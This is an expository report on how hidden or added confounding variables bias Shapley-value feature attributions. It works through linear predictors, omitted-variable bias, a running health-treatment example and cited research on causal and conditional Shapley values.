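# Confounding variables and Shapley explanations of predictive models

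## Shapley values, linear predictors and confounders

A Shapley explanation divides one prediction of a statistical or machine-learning model among the model's input variables. Suppose a model predicts that a patient will score 4 points above average on a health scale. The explanation gives each input variable a positive or negative share of those points, and the shares add up to 4. Lloyd Shapley proposed the method in 1953 for sharing a group's gains among its members. According to *shapr* (2025), a paper on the software package of that name, Štrumbelj and Kononenko were the first to apply it to predictions, in 2010. It became popular after Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that six existing explanation methods belonged to one family, proposed a Shapley-based method called SHAP and published the code.

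People who consult a Shapley explanation usually want to know either which inputs moved this prediction and how far, or what would happen in the world if somebody changed an input, for instance if the patient took more of a medicine. The answers can differ, often because of confounding. A confounder is a variable that causally influences both an input of the model and the outcome. For example, health-conscious people may take more of a medicine and also be healthier for other reasons, so a model can learn to predict good health from the medicine whether or not the medicine works. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of explanation methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) count confusing the two questions among the major sources of misinterpretation where the stakes are high.

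A *feature* is a variable that a model receives as input. A *linear predictor* is a model whose output is a constant plus a weighted sum of its features, and the weights are its *coefficients*. An *attribution* is the part of the difference between one prediction and the average prediction that an explanation assigns to one feature. Confounding causes problems even in linear predictors, which are simple enough for a reader to check every number by hand.

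### The average gain over all orders

*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) introduces the Shapley value with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. Suppose Ann alone brings in 10, Ben alone brings in 20, and the two together bring in 50. If Ann arrives first, she adds 10 and Ben then adds 40. If Ben arrives first, he adds 20 and Ann then adds 30. There is no reason to favor either order, so the Shapley value averages each person's contribution over both. Ann receives (10 + 30)/2 = 20 and Ben receives (40 + 20)/2 = 30, which add up to 50.

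For a model, the features take the place of the employees and the prediction takes the place of the profit. The Shapley value of a feature is the average gain from adding it, over all the orders in which one could add the features. Write v(S) for the model's prediction when only the features in the set S are known, and M for the number of features. Many orders put the same set S in front of feature j, and grouping them gives the usual formula:

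φⱼ = Σ s! (M − s − 1)! / M! × ( v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) )

The sum runs over every set S that does not contain j, including the empty set, and s is the number of features in S. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S come before j, since there are s! ways to arrange the features before j and (M − s − 1)! ways to arrange those after it. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, write out the formula for three features. Feature 1 comes first in two of the six orders and last in another two, so those gains each have a weight of 1/3. It comes after only feature 2 in one order and after only feature 3 in another, so those gains each have a weight of 1/6.

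The attributions for a case always sum to its prediction minus the average prediction. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) explain why in *Causal Shapley Values*. Within any single order of the features, each gain starts from the value at which the previous gain ended, so the intermediate values cancel. This leaves v with every feature known, which is the prediction, minus v with none known, which is the average prediction. The same difference remains in every order, so it is also the average over orders. Because the attributions explain how this case differs from the average case, a feature can matter a great deal to the model and still receive an attribution of zero for a person in whom it is ordinary. Aas and colleagues give the example of a model of car accidents, where the attributions for one driver add up to the difference between that driver's predicted risk and the mean risk of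 all licence holders.

Shapley values are the only division that combines this property with three others. Two features that add the same amount to every set receive equal shares. A feature that adds nothing to any set receives zero. If a game is the sum of two games, its shares are the sums of the shares in each. The zero-share property does not guarantee that a feature the model ignores will get no credit. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, points out that the properties concern v and not the model, and a feature outside the model's formula may still change v. Whether it does depends on how one defines v.

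### What a model predicts when features are unknown

The *value function* v(S) defines the model's prediction when only the features in S are known. It has to be chosen separately from the model because, as Lundberg and Lee note, most models cannot handle arbitrary patterns of missing inputs. For example, a model that predicts health from age and blood pressure has no output for age alone. Sarpong and Commey write that the value function is often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley-based attribution.

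The three rules that matter here have a common procedure. Each keeps the known features at their actual values, fills in the unknown ones many times over, runs the model on every completed case and averages the outputs. They differ in where the filled-in values come from:

- The *marginal Shapley value* fills in the unknown features from their overall distribution and ignores any correlation with the known ones.
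- The *conditional Shapley value* fills them in from their distribution given the known ones, and as a result it spreads credit among correlated features.
- The *causal Shapley value* fills them in as they would be if somebody had set the known features by intervention in the world, which requires a causal graph of the features.

Rozenfeld uses age and possession of a driving licence to show how filling in unknown features can produce impossible people. The same two features show how the marginal, conditional and causal rules differ. Suppose we know only that a person is twelve years old. The marginal rule draws the licence value from the whole population, so the model is run on many twelve-year-olds with licences. The conditional rule draws it from actual twelve-year-olds, so it fills in "no licence". The causal rule also fills in "no licence", because age determines who may hold one. Now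 suppose we know only that a person has a licence. The marginal rule draws ages from the whole population, including children, while the conditional rule draws them only from drivers. The causal rule agrees with the marginal rule in this case, because getting a licence does not change a person's age.

The marginal and conditional rules coincide when features are independent but generally differ when they are dependent, and researchers have argued for years over which is right. The split goes back to Lundberg and Lee, who defined their values with the conditional rule but suggested the marginal rule as an approximation because conditional distributions are hard to estimate. It persists in software, where the popular package shap mainly estimates marginal values and shapr estimates conditional ones, according to *Fast approximate estimation of conditional Shapley values when using a linear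 explainer* (2025).

Many papers call conditional values "observational" and marginal values "interventional". The intervention in question is on the model's inputs. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, separate the true features of an object from the numbers that someone plugs into the algorithm. If one of these numbers is overwritten, the others stay as they were, and the average output is exactly what the marginal rule gives. This could change a patient's recorded dose, for example, without changing anything about the patient. Chen and colleagues prefer the word "marginal" because a newcomer could easily think that "interventional" values measure the effects of real-world interventions. Heskes and colleagues keep "causal" for values that take account of how features influence one another in the real world.

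### The marginal Shapley value of a linear predictor

For a linear predictor the marginal rule leads to a very short formula. Let the predictor be

f(x) = b₀ + Σ bᵢxᵢ

with coefficients bᵢ, and let μᵢ be the mean of feature i in the population.

Start with v(S). Each known feature contributes bᵢxᵢ. Each unknown feature contributes bᵢ times whatever value the rule fills in, and since the rule draws these values from the feature's overall distribution, they average out to μᵢ. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, however strongly the terms correlate. Hence

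v(S) = b₀ + (sum of bᵢxᵢ over the known features) + (sum of bᵢμᵢ over the unknown features).

Next, add feature j to the known ones. A single term changes, from bⱼμⱼ to bⱼxⱼ, and the gain is bⱼxⱼ − bⱼμⱼ. The set S has dropped out of this expression. The gain is therefore the same in every order, and the average over all orders is that same number:

φⱼ = bⱼ(xⱼ − μⱼ)

The attribution is the coefficient times the deviation of the feature from its mean.

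A hypothetical model predicts a household's monthly electricity bill as 10 + 3 × (number of rooms) − 2 × (number of solar panels). The average household has 4 rooms and 1 panel, so the average prediction is 10 + 12 − 2 = 20. For a household with 6 rooms and 1 panel, the prediction is 10 + 18 − 2 = 26. The Shapley value is 3 × (6 − 4) = 6 for rooms and −2 × (1 − 1) = 0 for panels, which accounts for the difference of 6 from the average. Larger houses may well tend to have more panels, but that correlation does not affect these values.

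Published versions of the formula often assume independent features, but marginal values do not need this assumption. Aas and colleagues start their proof from the conditional value function and use independence only once, to replace the distribution of the unknown features given the known ones with the overall distribution. Marginal values use the overall distribution from the start, so the proof for them does not need that step. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, state the same formula for marginal values without assuming independence. Lundberg and Lee start the explanation from the constant b₀, which is correct if the features have mean zero. Otherwise, the starting point is the average prediction, b₀ + Σ bᵢμᵢ.

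A feature with a coefficient of zero always receives a marginal attribution of zero. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) contrasts this with conditional attributions, which can give credit to a feature absent from the formula unless it is independent of the others. The marginal attribution bⱼ(xⱼ − μⱼ) depends only on the feature's coefficient, value and mean, so two data sets with different causal histories yield the same marginal attributions for a given case if they lead to the same coefficients and means. If the means are fixed, a confounder can therefore change another feature's marginal attribution only by changing that feature's coefficient during fitting.

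### Causal graphs, interventions and confounders

A *causal graph* is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly influences. In the framework of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which *On the definition of a confounder* (VanderWeele and Shpitser, 2013) adopts, an equation gives each variable as a function of its direct causes and a random disturbance. The disturbances are independent of one another.

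The expression do(X = x) stands for an intervention that sets X to the value x from outside. The intervention replaces the right-hand side of the equation for X with the constant x, as *A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing the Causal Interpretation of Partial Regression* (2025) explains. In the graph, it removes the arrows into X and leaves everything else unchanged. A *causal effect* is the change in the outcome that results from setting a variable to a different value by intervention.

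Setting a variable differs from observing it. If we observe that a person takes a high dose, we also learn something about what led them to take it, and those causes may affect the outcome by other routes. We learn nothing about such causes if we assign the dose ourselves, for example by tossing a coin. Janzing and colleagues illustrate the difference with a graph in which a hidden common cause links a variable X₁ to its neighbours. Observing X₁ shifts the expected values of the neighbours, while intervening on X₁ breaks the link and leaves their distribution unchanged.

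This report uses *confounder* for a variable that causally influences both a feature and the outcome. Statisticians and epidemiologists traditionally used a looser definition, which counted any variable associated with the treatment, and with the outcome among people given the same treatment. VanderWeele and Shpitser reject this definition because adjusting for some of the variables it includes creates bias where there was none. They compare six candidate definitions against two requirements: adjusting for all confounders should remove the confounding, and each confounder should, in some context, help to reduce or remove bias. The one definition that meets both says that a confounder is a member of some set of variables, none of them a consequence of the treatment, that is sufficient to remove the confounding but would not be if any variable were dropped. In the example below, their definition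 and the simpler one used here identify the same variable.

The *total effect* of a variable is its effect through all routes together, which a randomised experiment measures. The *direct effect* is its effect with the other variables held fixed. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, illustrates the difference with a contraceptive pill that doctors suspected of causing thrombosis. Pregnancy also raises the risk of thrombosis, so the pill might raise the risk directly while lowering it by preventing pregnancies. The total effect combines the two. When all the equations are linear, each arrow has a coefficient, the effect along a route is the product of the coefficients on it, and the total effect is the sum over all routes that follow the arrows from the variable to the outcome.

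### The running example

One invented population serves for all the calculations that follow. Z is a person's health consciousness. X₁ is the amount of a treatment that the person takes, and the treatment works. X₂ is the strength of a habit, say drinking a fashionable herbal tea, which does nothing for health. Y is a later measure of health. Each variable measures the distance from the population average, so that 0 means average and negative values mean less than average. The equations are

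X₁ = Z + U₁

X₂ = Z + U₂

Y = X₁ + 2Z + noise

Z, U₁ and U₂ are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. U₁ and U₂ represent everything else that leads people to take the treatment or drink the tea, such as a doctor's advice or a taste for tea. The noise has mean 0 and is independent of the rest. Health-conscious people take more of the treatment and drink more of the tea. They also do other things that improve their health directly, such as sleeping well, and the term 2Z represents the effect of those things.

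The person whose prediction needs explaining has x₁ = 2, x₂ = 2 and z = 1. This person is moderately health-conscious, and takes more of the treatment and drinks more of the tea than expected from health consciousness alone. The equation for Y gives an expected outcome of 2 + 2 × 1 = 4, compared with a population average of 0.

Because the equations are known, so are the true effects on Y of raising each variable by one unit:

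| Variable | Direct effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|
| X₁, the treatment | 1 | 1 |
| X₂, the tea | 0 | 0 |
| Z, health consciousness | 2 | 3 |

Only Z has different entries in the two columns. It affects Y directly, with a coefficient of 2, and also through the treatment, where the two coefficients of 1 multiply to 1. Z does not affect Y through the tea, because no arrow leads from X₂ to Y.

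Z is a strong confounder for both of the other variables. Among people with a tea habit of 2, average health consciousness is 1, since Z accounts for half of the variance of X₂. Their average treatment is also 1, so their average health is 1 + 2 × 1 = 3. If an experimenter made everyone drink that much tea, average health would stay at 0. People who choose a treatment level of 2 have an average health of 4, while people whom an experimenter assigned to that level would average 2, which is a smaller gap than for tea but still a wide one.

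The tea is a *proxy* for Z, meaning that it carries information about Z without being identical to it. It is not a confounder and influences neither the treatment nor health, but it would pass the traditional test for one, because it correlates with the treatment and, among people on the same treatment, with health. Adjusting for the tea removes only some of the bias in an estimate of the treatment's effect. VanderWeele and Shpitser propose calling such variables "surrogate confounders".

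For the person in the example, one more unit of treatment would raise expected health from 4 to 5, while extra tea would not change it. One more unit of health consciousness would raise expected health to 7 if the treatment also rose, and to 6 if the treatment stayed at 2.

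## When the confounder is left out of the model

Developers often have to fit a predictor without the confounder. Perhaps nobody measured it, as is likely with health consciousness, or somebody removed it on purpose, as with ethnicity in a hiring model. Information can also be lost between the raw data and the model. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, point out that a language model's numerical representation of a text may lack details that a human reader would notice. Sarpong and Commey list the interaction between attribution and hidden confounders as an open problem in their field. For linear predictors, however, a standard result from econometrics is enough to work out this interaction.

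### The omitted-variable formula

Suppose that the outcome follows the equation

Y = β₀ + Σ βⱼXⱼ + γZ + noise

where βⱼ is the direct effect of feature j, γ is the direct effect of the confounder Z, and the noise is uncorrelated with Z and with all the features. A developer who has no data on Z fits a linear predictor to the features alone by least squares, the usual method, which picks the coefficients with the smallest average squared error.

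At that minimum, the prediction errors are uncorrelated with every feature. If they were correlated with a feature, a small change to its coefficient would reduce the squared error. Conversely, a linear predictor whose errors are uncorrelated with every feature is the least-squares predictor.

Now apply least squares to Z itself. Let w₀ + Σ wⱼXⱼ be the best linear guess of Z from the features, and let r be the part of Z that this guess misses. By the argument just given, r is uncorrelated with every feature. Replacing Z in the equation for Y with the guess plus r gives

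Y = (β₀ + γw₀) + Σ (βⱼ + γwⱼ)Xⱼ + (γr + noise)

The last bracket is uncorrelated with every feature, so the rest of the right-hand side must be the least-squares predictor. Its coefficients are

bⱼ = βⱼ + γwⱼ

Each feature's coefficient is the sum of its own effect and a bias term. The bias term is the confounder's effect multiplied by the feature's weight in the best linear prediction of the confounder from the features. Ćevid, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2018), in *Spectral Deconfounding via Perturbed Sparse Linear Models*, give the same result in matrix form for any number of features and confounders. Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Long Story Short*, call the regression without the hidden variable "short" and the one with it "long". The difference between a feature's coefficients in the two regressions is the *omitted variable bias*. More data does not reduce this bias,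 because the derivation already assumes the developer knows all the averages and correlations exactly.

A hidden variable can influence both a feature and the outcome without causing bias if its weight is zero. Chernozhukov and colleagues give an example where the treatment is the square of a normally distributed confounder U, and the outcome depends on both the treatment and U. U completely determines the treatment but is uncorrelated with it, so the short regression, which omits U, still gives the right coefficient.

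The marginal Shapley value of a linear predictor is the coefficient times the feature's deviation from its mean, so it splits in the same way:

φⱼ = βⱼ(xⱼ − μⱼ) + γwⱼ(xⱼ − μⱼ)

The first part reflects the feature's own effect, and the second comes from the confounder. Over all features, the second parts sum to γ times the difference between the best linear prediction of Z for this person and the average of Z.

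### The treatment and the tea without Z

In the running example, the treatment X₁ and the tea X₂ each have a variance of 2 and a covariance of 1 with each other and with Z. They are equally good indicators of Z, so they have the same weight w in the best linear guess. The guess must have the same covariance with X₁ as Z does, which gives 2w + w = 1 and w = 1/3. With γ = 2, each coefficient rises by 2/3. The fitted predictor is

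f(x) = 5/3 x₁ + 2/3 x₂

For the person with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 2, the attributions are as follows.

| Feature | Coefficient | Part from its own effect | Part from Z | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁, the treatment | 5/3 | 2 | 4/3 | 10/3 |
| X₂, the tea | 2/3 | 0 | 4/3 | 4/3 |
| Both | | 2 | 8/3 | 14/3 |

The tea, which has no effect on health, receives more than a quarter of the credit. The treatment does work, but its attribution is two-thirds larger than its own effect warrants. The prediction of 4.67 is also above this person's expected outcome of 4, because people who take this much treatment and drink this much tea have an average health consciousness of 4/3, while this person's is 1.

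Raising the recorded value of X₂ by one unit raises the prediction by 0.67, but actually drinking one more unit of tea does not change a person's health. For the treatment, raising the recorded value by one unit raises the prediction by 1.67, while actually receiving one more unit changes health by 1. The attributions describe the predictor exactly, since its output does depend on tea with a coefficient of 2/3. Reading them as effects on health is a mistake, and no refinement of the Shapley calculation on this predictor's coefficients will separate the 2/3 that came from Z from the rest.

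The same arithmetic applies when a developer removes a variable for fairness. Chen and colleagues note that a linear model may still depend on an excluded sensitive feature through correlated features. Žliobaitė (2017), in *Fairness-aware machine learning*, therefore argues for keeping the sensitive variable during training, so that analysts can tell which part of an observed inequality is justifiable, and then leaving it out of the final decision model.

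### How the credit spreads over many features

If the treatment were the only feature, its coefficient would be 2. Adding the tea lowers it to 5/3, closer to the true effect of 1, because the tea's coefficient absorbs part of Z's effect. Adding more proxies lowers it further. Suppose the model has k features, including the treatment, and each is Z plus independent noise of variance 1. By symmetry, they all have the same weight w in the best linear prediction of Z. Each has variance 2 and a covariance of 1 with each of the other k − 1, so 2w + (k − 1)w = 1 and w = 1/(k + 1). Since Z's effect on the outcome is 2, each coefficient is too large by 2/(k + 1), and their sum is too large by 2k/(k + 1).

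| Number of features | Error in each coefficient | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 1.60 |
| 9 | 0.20 | 1.80 |
| 99 | 0.02 | 1.98 |

As the number of features grows, the error in each coefficient shrinks towards zero, but the sum of these errors grows towards 2, the full direct effect of Z. With 99 features, each attribution looks nearly correct on its own, but adding them up under a heading such as "lifestyle" credits lifestyle with almost all of the direct effect of health consciousness.

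Ćevid and colleagues prove a more general version of the first half of this result. If each confounder correlates with many features, the sum of the squared errors in the coefficients is roughly inversely proportional to the number of features. They stress that this condition is necessary. If a confounder correlates with only one feature, all the error is in that feature's coefficient, however many other features the model has.

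Adding features does not always bring the treatment's coefficient closer to its true effect. Suppose the developer adds a complete record of U₁, the other influences on how much treatment people take, such as a doctor's advice. U₁ is independent of Z, but Z = X₁ − U₁, so the model can now compute Z exactly from the two features. The treatment's coefficient becomes 1 + 2 = 3, that of U₁ becomes −2, and the tea's falls to 0. Our person has u₁ = 1, so the attributions are 6 for the treatment, −2 for U₁ and 0 for the tea, which add up to the expected outcome of 4. The model's predictions have no error apart from the noise, but it overstates the treatment's effect threefold.

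Chernozhukov and colleagues describe the general pattern behind this. When the observed features explain more of the outcome, omitted variables can bias the estimated treatment effect less. When they explain more of the treatment, less variation in the treatment is left for estimating its effect, so a hidden confounder can bias the estimate more. In the example, once U₁ is in the model, all the remaining variation in the treatment comes from Z.

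### A harmful treatment with a positive attribution

If the treatment in the running example did slight harm, with an effect of −0.5 instead of 1, the weights in the guess of Z would stay the same and the fitted coefficient would be −0.5 + 2/3, or about +0.17. The person with x₁ = 2 would receive an attribution of +0.33 for a treatment that lowered their expected health by 1 point. With the treatment as the only feature, the coefficient would be +0.5. Adding a second, equally good proxy alongside the tea would bring the coefficient down to 0, and only with a third would it turn negative, at −0.1.

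The sign flips whenever γwⱼ is opposite in sign to βⱼ and larger in size. A positive attribution for an above-average value therefore does not establish even the direction of the feature's effect, unless there is reason to think the omitted confounder's influence is small compared with the feature's own. According to *Sign Hacking with Auxiliary Variable Exploration in the Age of Big Data* (2026), Leamer derived the first condition for such reversals in 1975, and later authors extended the work from variables an analyst drops to variables an analyst adds.

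In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) simulated data from several environments that differed in the average level of a hidden confounder. Within each environment the outcome rose with the feature X, but a linear regression on X over all the data sloped downwards, an instance of Simpson's paradox. Three training methods designed to handle differences between environments gave similar results. When they added summary statistics of X for each environment, which carry some information about the confounder, the slope had the right sign. Adding a direct proxy for the confounder improved the predictions further.

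### Education and ability

The problem also arises with nonlinear predictors. *Data-Faithful Feature Attribution* (Sun, Xia and Liu, 2024) illustrates it with a model that predicts weekly income from education and working time, with ability unobserved. Ability is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and education is ability plus an independent variable with the same distribution. Working time also lies between 0 and 1 and is independent of ability and education. Income is education times working time, plus ability.

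Sun and colleagues calculate the conditional Shapley value of education twice for a person with an education of 1.5 and a working time of 1. They report 0.875 for a model that predicts income as well as the two features allow, and 0.625 for the product of education and working time alone, which is how education enters into income. Both figures appear to be 0.25 too high because of one entry in their table. The entry is 0.5 for the average of the product when working time is 1 and education is unknown, but it should be 1 because average education is 1.

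With that correction, education contributes 0.25 to the product if it comes first (from 0.5 to 0.75) and 0.5 if it comes second (from 1 to 1.5), for an average of 0.375. The model's predictions also include its estimate of ability. Average ability is 0.5 in the population and 0.75 among people with an education of 1.5, so education gains another 0.25 in either order and its attribution is 0.625. Working time also receives 0.625, in both calculations, because it carries no information about ability. The excess credit for education is 0.25 with or without the correction. The omitted-variable formula gives the same number by multiplying the effect of ability (1), the weight of education in the best guess of ability (1/2), and the amount by which this person's education exceeds the average (0.5).

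Sun and colleagues also derive the error for any number of features, however the outcome depends on them, provided that the hidden influence ε is added to the features' effect. The error in a conditional Shapley value is given by the Shapley formula with v(S) replaced by E[ε | S], the average hidden influence among cases that share this person's values for the features in S. The errors are therefore Shapley values that divide the predicted hidden influence among the features.

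For values based on interventions, the paper gives the same expression with do() in it. If we take that expression literally, the error would be zero, because giving people more education does not change their ability in this example. But there is still an error, because the model's estimate of ability rises with the education figure entered, whatever the reason for the change. In the linear case, this error is the γwⱼ(xⱼ − μⱼ) found above.

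Sun and colleagues estimated the size of such errors using wage data on 758 people in the United States. They trained one model without two test scores that indicate ability and a second model with them, then compared how much of people's pay each attributed to differences in education. The first model's figure was off by 55 to 57 per cent relative to the second's. This measure is rough because test scores are only proxies for ability, and it does not show whether the first figure was too high or too low. In a larger census data set without ability scores, using instrumental variables to correct for hidden confounding lowered the average share for one year of education only from 0.0218 to 0.0206.

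### Good predictions and when they fail

The fitted model can still predict well. The extra 2/3 in each coefficient reduces the prediction error, because people who take more treatment and drink more tea are healthier than the treatment alone would make them. A developer who replaced the coefficients with the true effects of 1 and 0 would lose this information. *Anchor Data Augmentation* (2023) notes that causal coefficients give conservative predictions on the training distribution, where least squares is optimal.

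The advantage lasts as long as the link between Z and the features does. The table compares three predictors by their average squared error, excluding the noise that no predictor can remove. In the first column, people behave as they did in the training data. In the second, an experimenter assigns the tea at random, and in the third, the experimenter assigns both the treatment and the tea at random. The randomly assigned values have the same mean and variance as in the training data.

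| Predictor | As in training | Tea at random | Both at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5/3 x₁ + 2/3 x₂ (least squares on both) | 1.33 | 3.11 | 5.78 |
| 2x₁ (least squares on the treatment) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| x₁ (true effects) | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

A different predictor is best in each column. When tea drinking is random, it gives no information about health consciousness, so the tea term only adds error. When the treatment is random too, the predictor with the true effects has the lowest error. Its error is the same in every column because it does not use the link to health consciousness.

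A change in Z alone has a different result. Suppose a campaign raises everybody's health consciousness by 1 and the equations don't change. Average treatment and tea both rise by 1, and average health rises by 3. The average prediction rises by 2.33 under least squares on both features, but only by 1 under the true effects. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, find the same contrast in a linear model with one observed cause, one hidden cause and a proxy for the hidden one. Shifts in the average of the hidden cause only make the proxy more useful, but adding enough noise to the proxy makes it harmful. Under their condition, the proxy starts to harm a predictor fitted to undisturbed data when the variance of the added noise exceeds twice that of the proxy's original noise.

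Links of this kind can break without any experiment. *Robustness to Spurious Correlations via Human Annotations* (2020) gives the example of a model that predicts heart disease from features such as obesity. Its developers train it on the general population and then apply it to recent smokers at a rehabilitation centre. The features do not include smoking, and the relation between obesity and heart disease differs in the new group. If smoking is the only unmeasured variable that has changed, a model that included smoking could still rely on the relation it had learned.

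Many real shifts seem to be milder than that. Reddy and colleagues cite a study by Nastl and Hardt of 16 tabular data sets, in which models using all available features beat models using only causal features, both on the original data and on data from new environments. Reddy and colleagues attribute this to hidden confounders, for which the non-causal features act as proxies. If they are right, good performance in a new hospital or a new state is weak evidence that a model's coefficients are causal effects, since a model can perform well by using proxies like the tea.

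## When the confounder is added to the model

Suppose the developer finds a way to measure health consciousness exactly and refits the running example's predictor with Z as a third feature. With enough data, least squares now recovers the equation for Y:

f(x) = x₁ + 0·x₂ + 2z

For the person with x₁ = 2, x₂ = 2 and z = 1, the marginal Shapley values change as follows.

| Feature | Without Z | With Z | Change |
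|---|---|---|---|
| X₁, the treatment | 10/3 | 2 | −4/3 |
| X₂, the tea | 4/3 | 0 | −4/3 |
| Z, health consciousness | not in the model | 2 | +2 |
| Sum (the prediction) | 14/3 | 4 | −2/3 |

The tea loses all its credit and the treatment loses 40 per cent of its credit, although nothing about the person has changed. Z receives 2 of the 8/3 points that the other features lose. The remaining 2/3 is the fall in the prediction from 4.67 to 4, which is this person's true expected outcome.

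### Where the credit goes

The omitted-variable formula explains each entry in the table. Without Z, feature j has the coefficient βⱼ + γwⱼ, where wⱼ is its weight in the best linear guess of Z. With Z, its coefficient is βⱼ. Subtracting the two attributions gives

change for feature j = −γwⱼ(xⱼ − μⱼ)

so each feature gives back exactly what it had absorbed from Z. The confounder receives its own coefficient times its own deviation, γ(z − μ_Z), where μ_Z is its mean. Adding everything up gives

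change in the prediction = γ × [ (z − μ_Z) − Σ wⱼ(xⱼ − μⱼ) ]

The bracket is the part of Z that the features could not predict, called r in the previous section. For our person, the treatment and the tea suggest a health consciousness of 4/3, but the true value is 1. So r = −1/3, and the prediction changes by 2 × (−1/3) = −2/3.

For a person whose health consciousness is exactly what the features suggest, r is zero, so adding Z changes only how the prediction is divided among the features. Other people's predictions can change a lot. Someone with the same treatment and tea but z = 2 used to get the same explanation as our person, because the old model did not use Z. The new model predicts 6 for them and attributes 4 of it to Z. Over the whole population r averages zero, so the changes in the predictions cancel out. Their average square is γ² times the variance of r, or 4 × 1/3 = 1.33, which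 equals the average squared error of the model without Z on people like those in its training data.

Adding Z to the model can also reverse the sign of the treatment's attribution. In the variant where the treatment was slightly harmful, with an effect of −0.5, its attribution for our person was +0.33 without Z and is −1 with Z.

This algebra holds for any feature Z that a developer adds to a least-squares model, whether or not Z is a confounder, with β and γ as the coefficients in the larger model. Zoh, Thomas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* that reversing the arrow between a confounder and the exposure need not alter the correlations among the variables. The treatment would then affect the outcome partly through Z. Least squares would return the same coefficients and the table above would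 be the same, but subtracting Z's share from the treatment would now remove part of the treatment's real effect.

### The ranking over a whole population

Analysts often summarise a model by averaging the absolute size of each feature's attributions over many people. A normally distributed feature is, on average, about 0.80 standard deviations from its mean. The treatment and the tea each have a standard deviation of √2, so their average distance is 1.13. For Z it is 0.80. Multiplying these distances by the coefficients gives the global ranking.

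| Feature | Mean absolute attribution without Z | With Z |
|---|---|---|
| X₁, the treatment | 1.88 | 1.13 |
| X₂, the tea | 0.75 | 0 |
| Z, health consciousness | not in the model | 1.60 |

The treatment drops from first place to second, and its mean absolute attribution falls from 1.88 to 1.13 because its coefficient is no longer inflated. It ranks second because, in this population, differences in health consciousness move the predictions more than differences in treatment do. If everybody took nearly the same dose, the treatment's mean absolute attribution would be close to zero, even though one more unit would still raise health by 1.

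### Which confounders receive credit

A confounder's attribution depends on its partial coefficient, which is its coefficient in a model that also contains the other features. The confounder's correlation with the outcome can be a poor guide to this coefficient.

Suppose health consciousness (Z) improves health (Y) only by leading people to take the treatment (X₁), so that Y = X₁ + noise. Z still correlates with the treatment, the tea and health, and its correlation with health is 0.58 if the noise has variance 1. But Z adds no predictive information once the model includes the treatment, so least squares gives it a coefficient of 0. Every person's attribution for Z is therefore zero, although raising health consciousness by one unit would still raise health by 1. In this variant, adding Z also leaves the coefficients of the treatment and the tea unchanged at 1 and 0.

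A confounder can also have a nonzero attribution when it is uncorrelated with the outcome. Suppose health-conscious people also exercise so hard that they injure themselves, which gives Z a direct effect of −1 on health, so that Y = X₁ − Z + noise. The benefit through the treatment and the harm from the injuries cancel, so Z has no correlation with health, but its coefficient and its attribution for our person are both −1. A developer who screened features by their correlation with the outcome would discard Z, and the treatment's coefficient would drop from its true value of 1 to 2/3.

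Z's credit also depends on the other variables in the model. If the developer in the original example adds Z but has no record of the treatment, Z's coefficient is 3 instead of 2, because Z also stands in for the treatment that health-conscious people take.

*ConfoundingSHAP* (2026) uses Shapley values to measure how much confounding bias each variable removes when one adjusts for it. The players are the variables one could adjust for, and the value of a set is the bias that adjusting for it removes from a comparison. In the running example, the treatment's coefficient is 2 with no adjustment, a bias of 1. Adjusting for the tea lowers the bias to 2/3, and adjusting for Z lowers it to 0, with or without the tea. Z removes 1 if it comes first and 2/3 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 5/6. The tea removes 1/3 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its share is 1/6.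 The tea gets some credit because it is a partial substitute for Z, although its attribution in the model's predictions is zero. These shares describe one chosen treatment in the whole population, so an ordinary attribution plot does not show them.

### A confounder measured with error

Health consciousness is hard to measure directly, so the developer would probably use a questionnaire. Suppose its score is Z plus independent noise with a variance of 1. The score is then as good an indicator of Z as the treatment or the tea. Each of the three has a weight of 1/4 in the best guess of Z, so with γ = 2 each coefficient includes 0.5 from the effect of Z. The coefficients are 1.5 for the treatment and 0.5 each for the tea and the score.

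If our person scores 1, the attributions are 3, 1 and 0.5, and the prediction is 4.5. Even with the questionnaire added, the explanation is almost the same as it was without Z. The score's attribution is a quarter of what Z would receive, so a reader could easily conclude that health consciousness hardly matters.

The *reliability* of a measurement is the proportion of its variance that comes from what it is meant to measure. If the noise variance is s², the coefficients are 2s²/(3s² + 1) for the tea, 1 + 2s²/(3s² + 1) for the treatment, and 2/(3s² + 1) for the score.

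| Reliability of the score | Treatment | Tea | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (exact) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.8 | 1.29 | 0.29 | 1.14 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 1.55 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| no score | 1.67 | 0.67 | not in the model |

Psychologists conventionally accept a reliability of about 0.8 for a whole scale, and 0.4 is fairly typical for a single question (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016, *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*). Even at 0.8, more than 40 per cent of the original bias remains. Some measurements are far less reliable. Zoh and colleagues cite pooled data from five large studies in which self-reports explained less than 10 per cent of the variance in true energy intake. Adding a score with a reliability of 0.1 to the model would lower the tea's coefficient only from 0.67 to 0.64.

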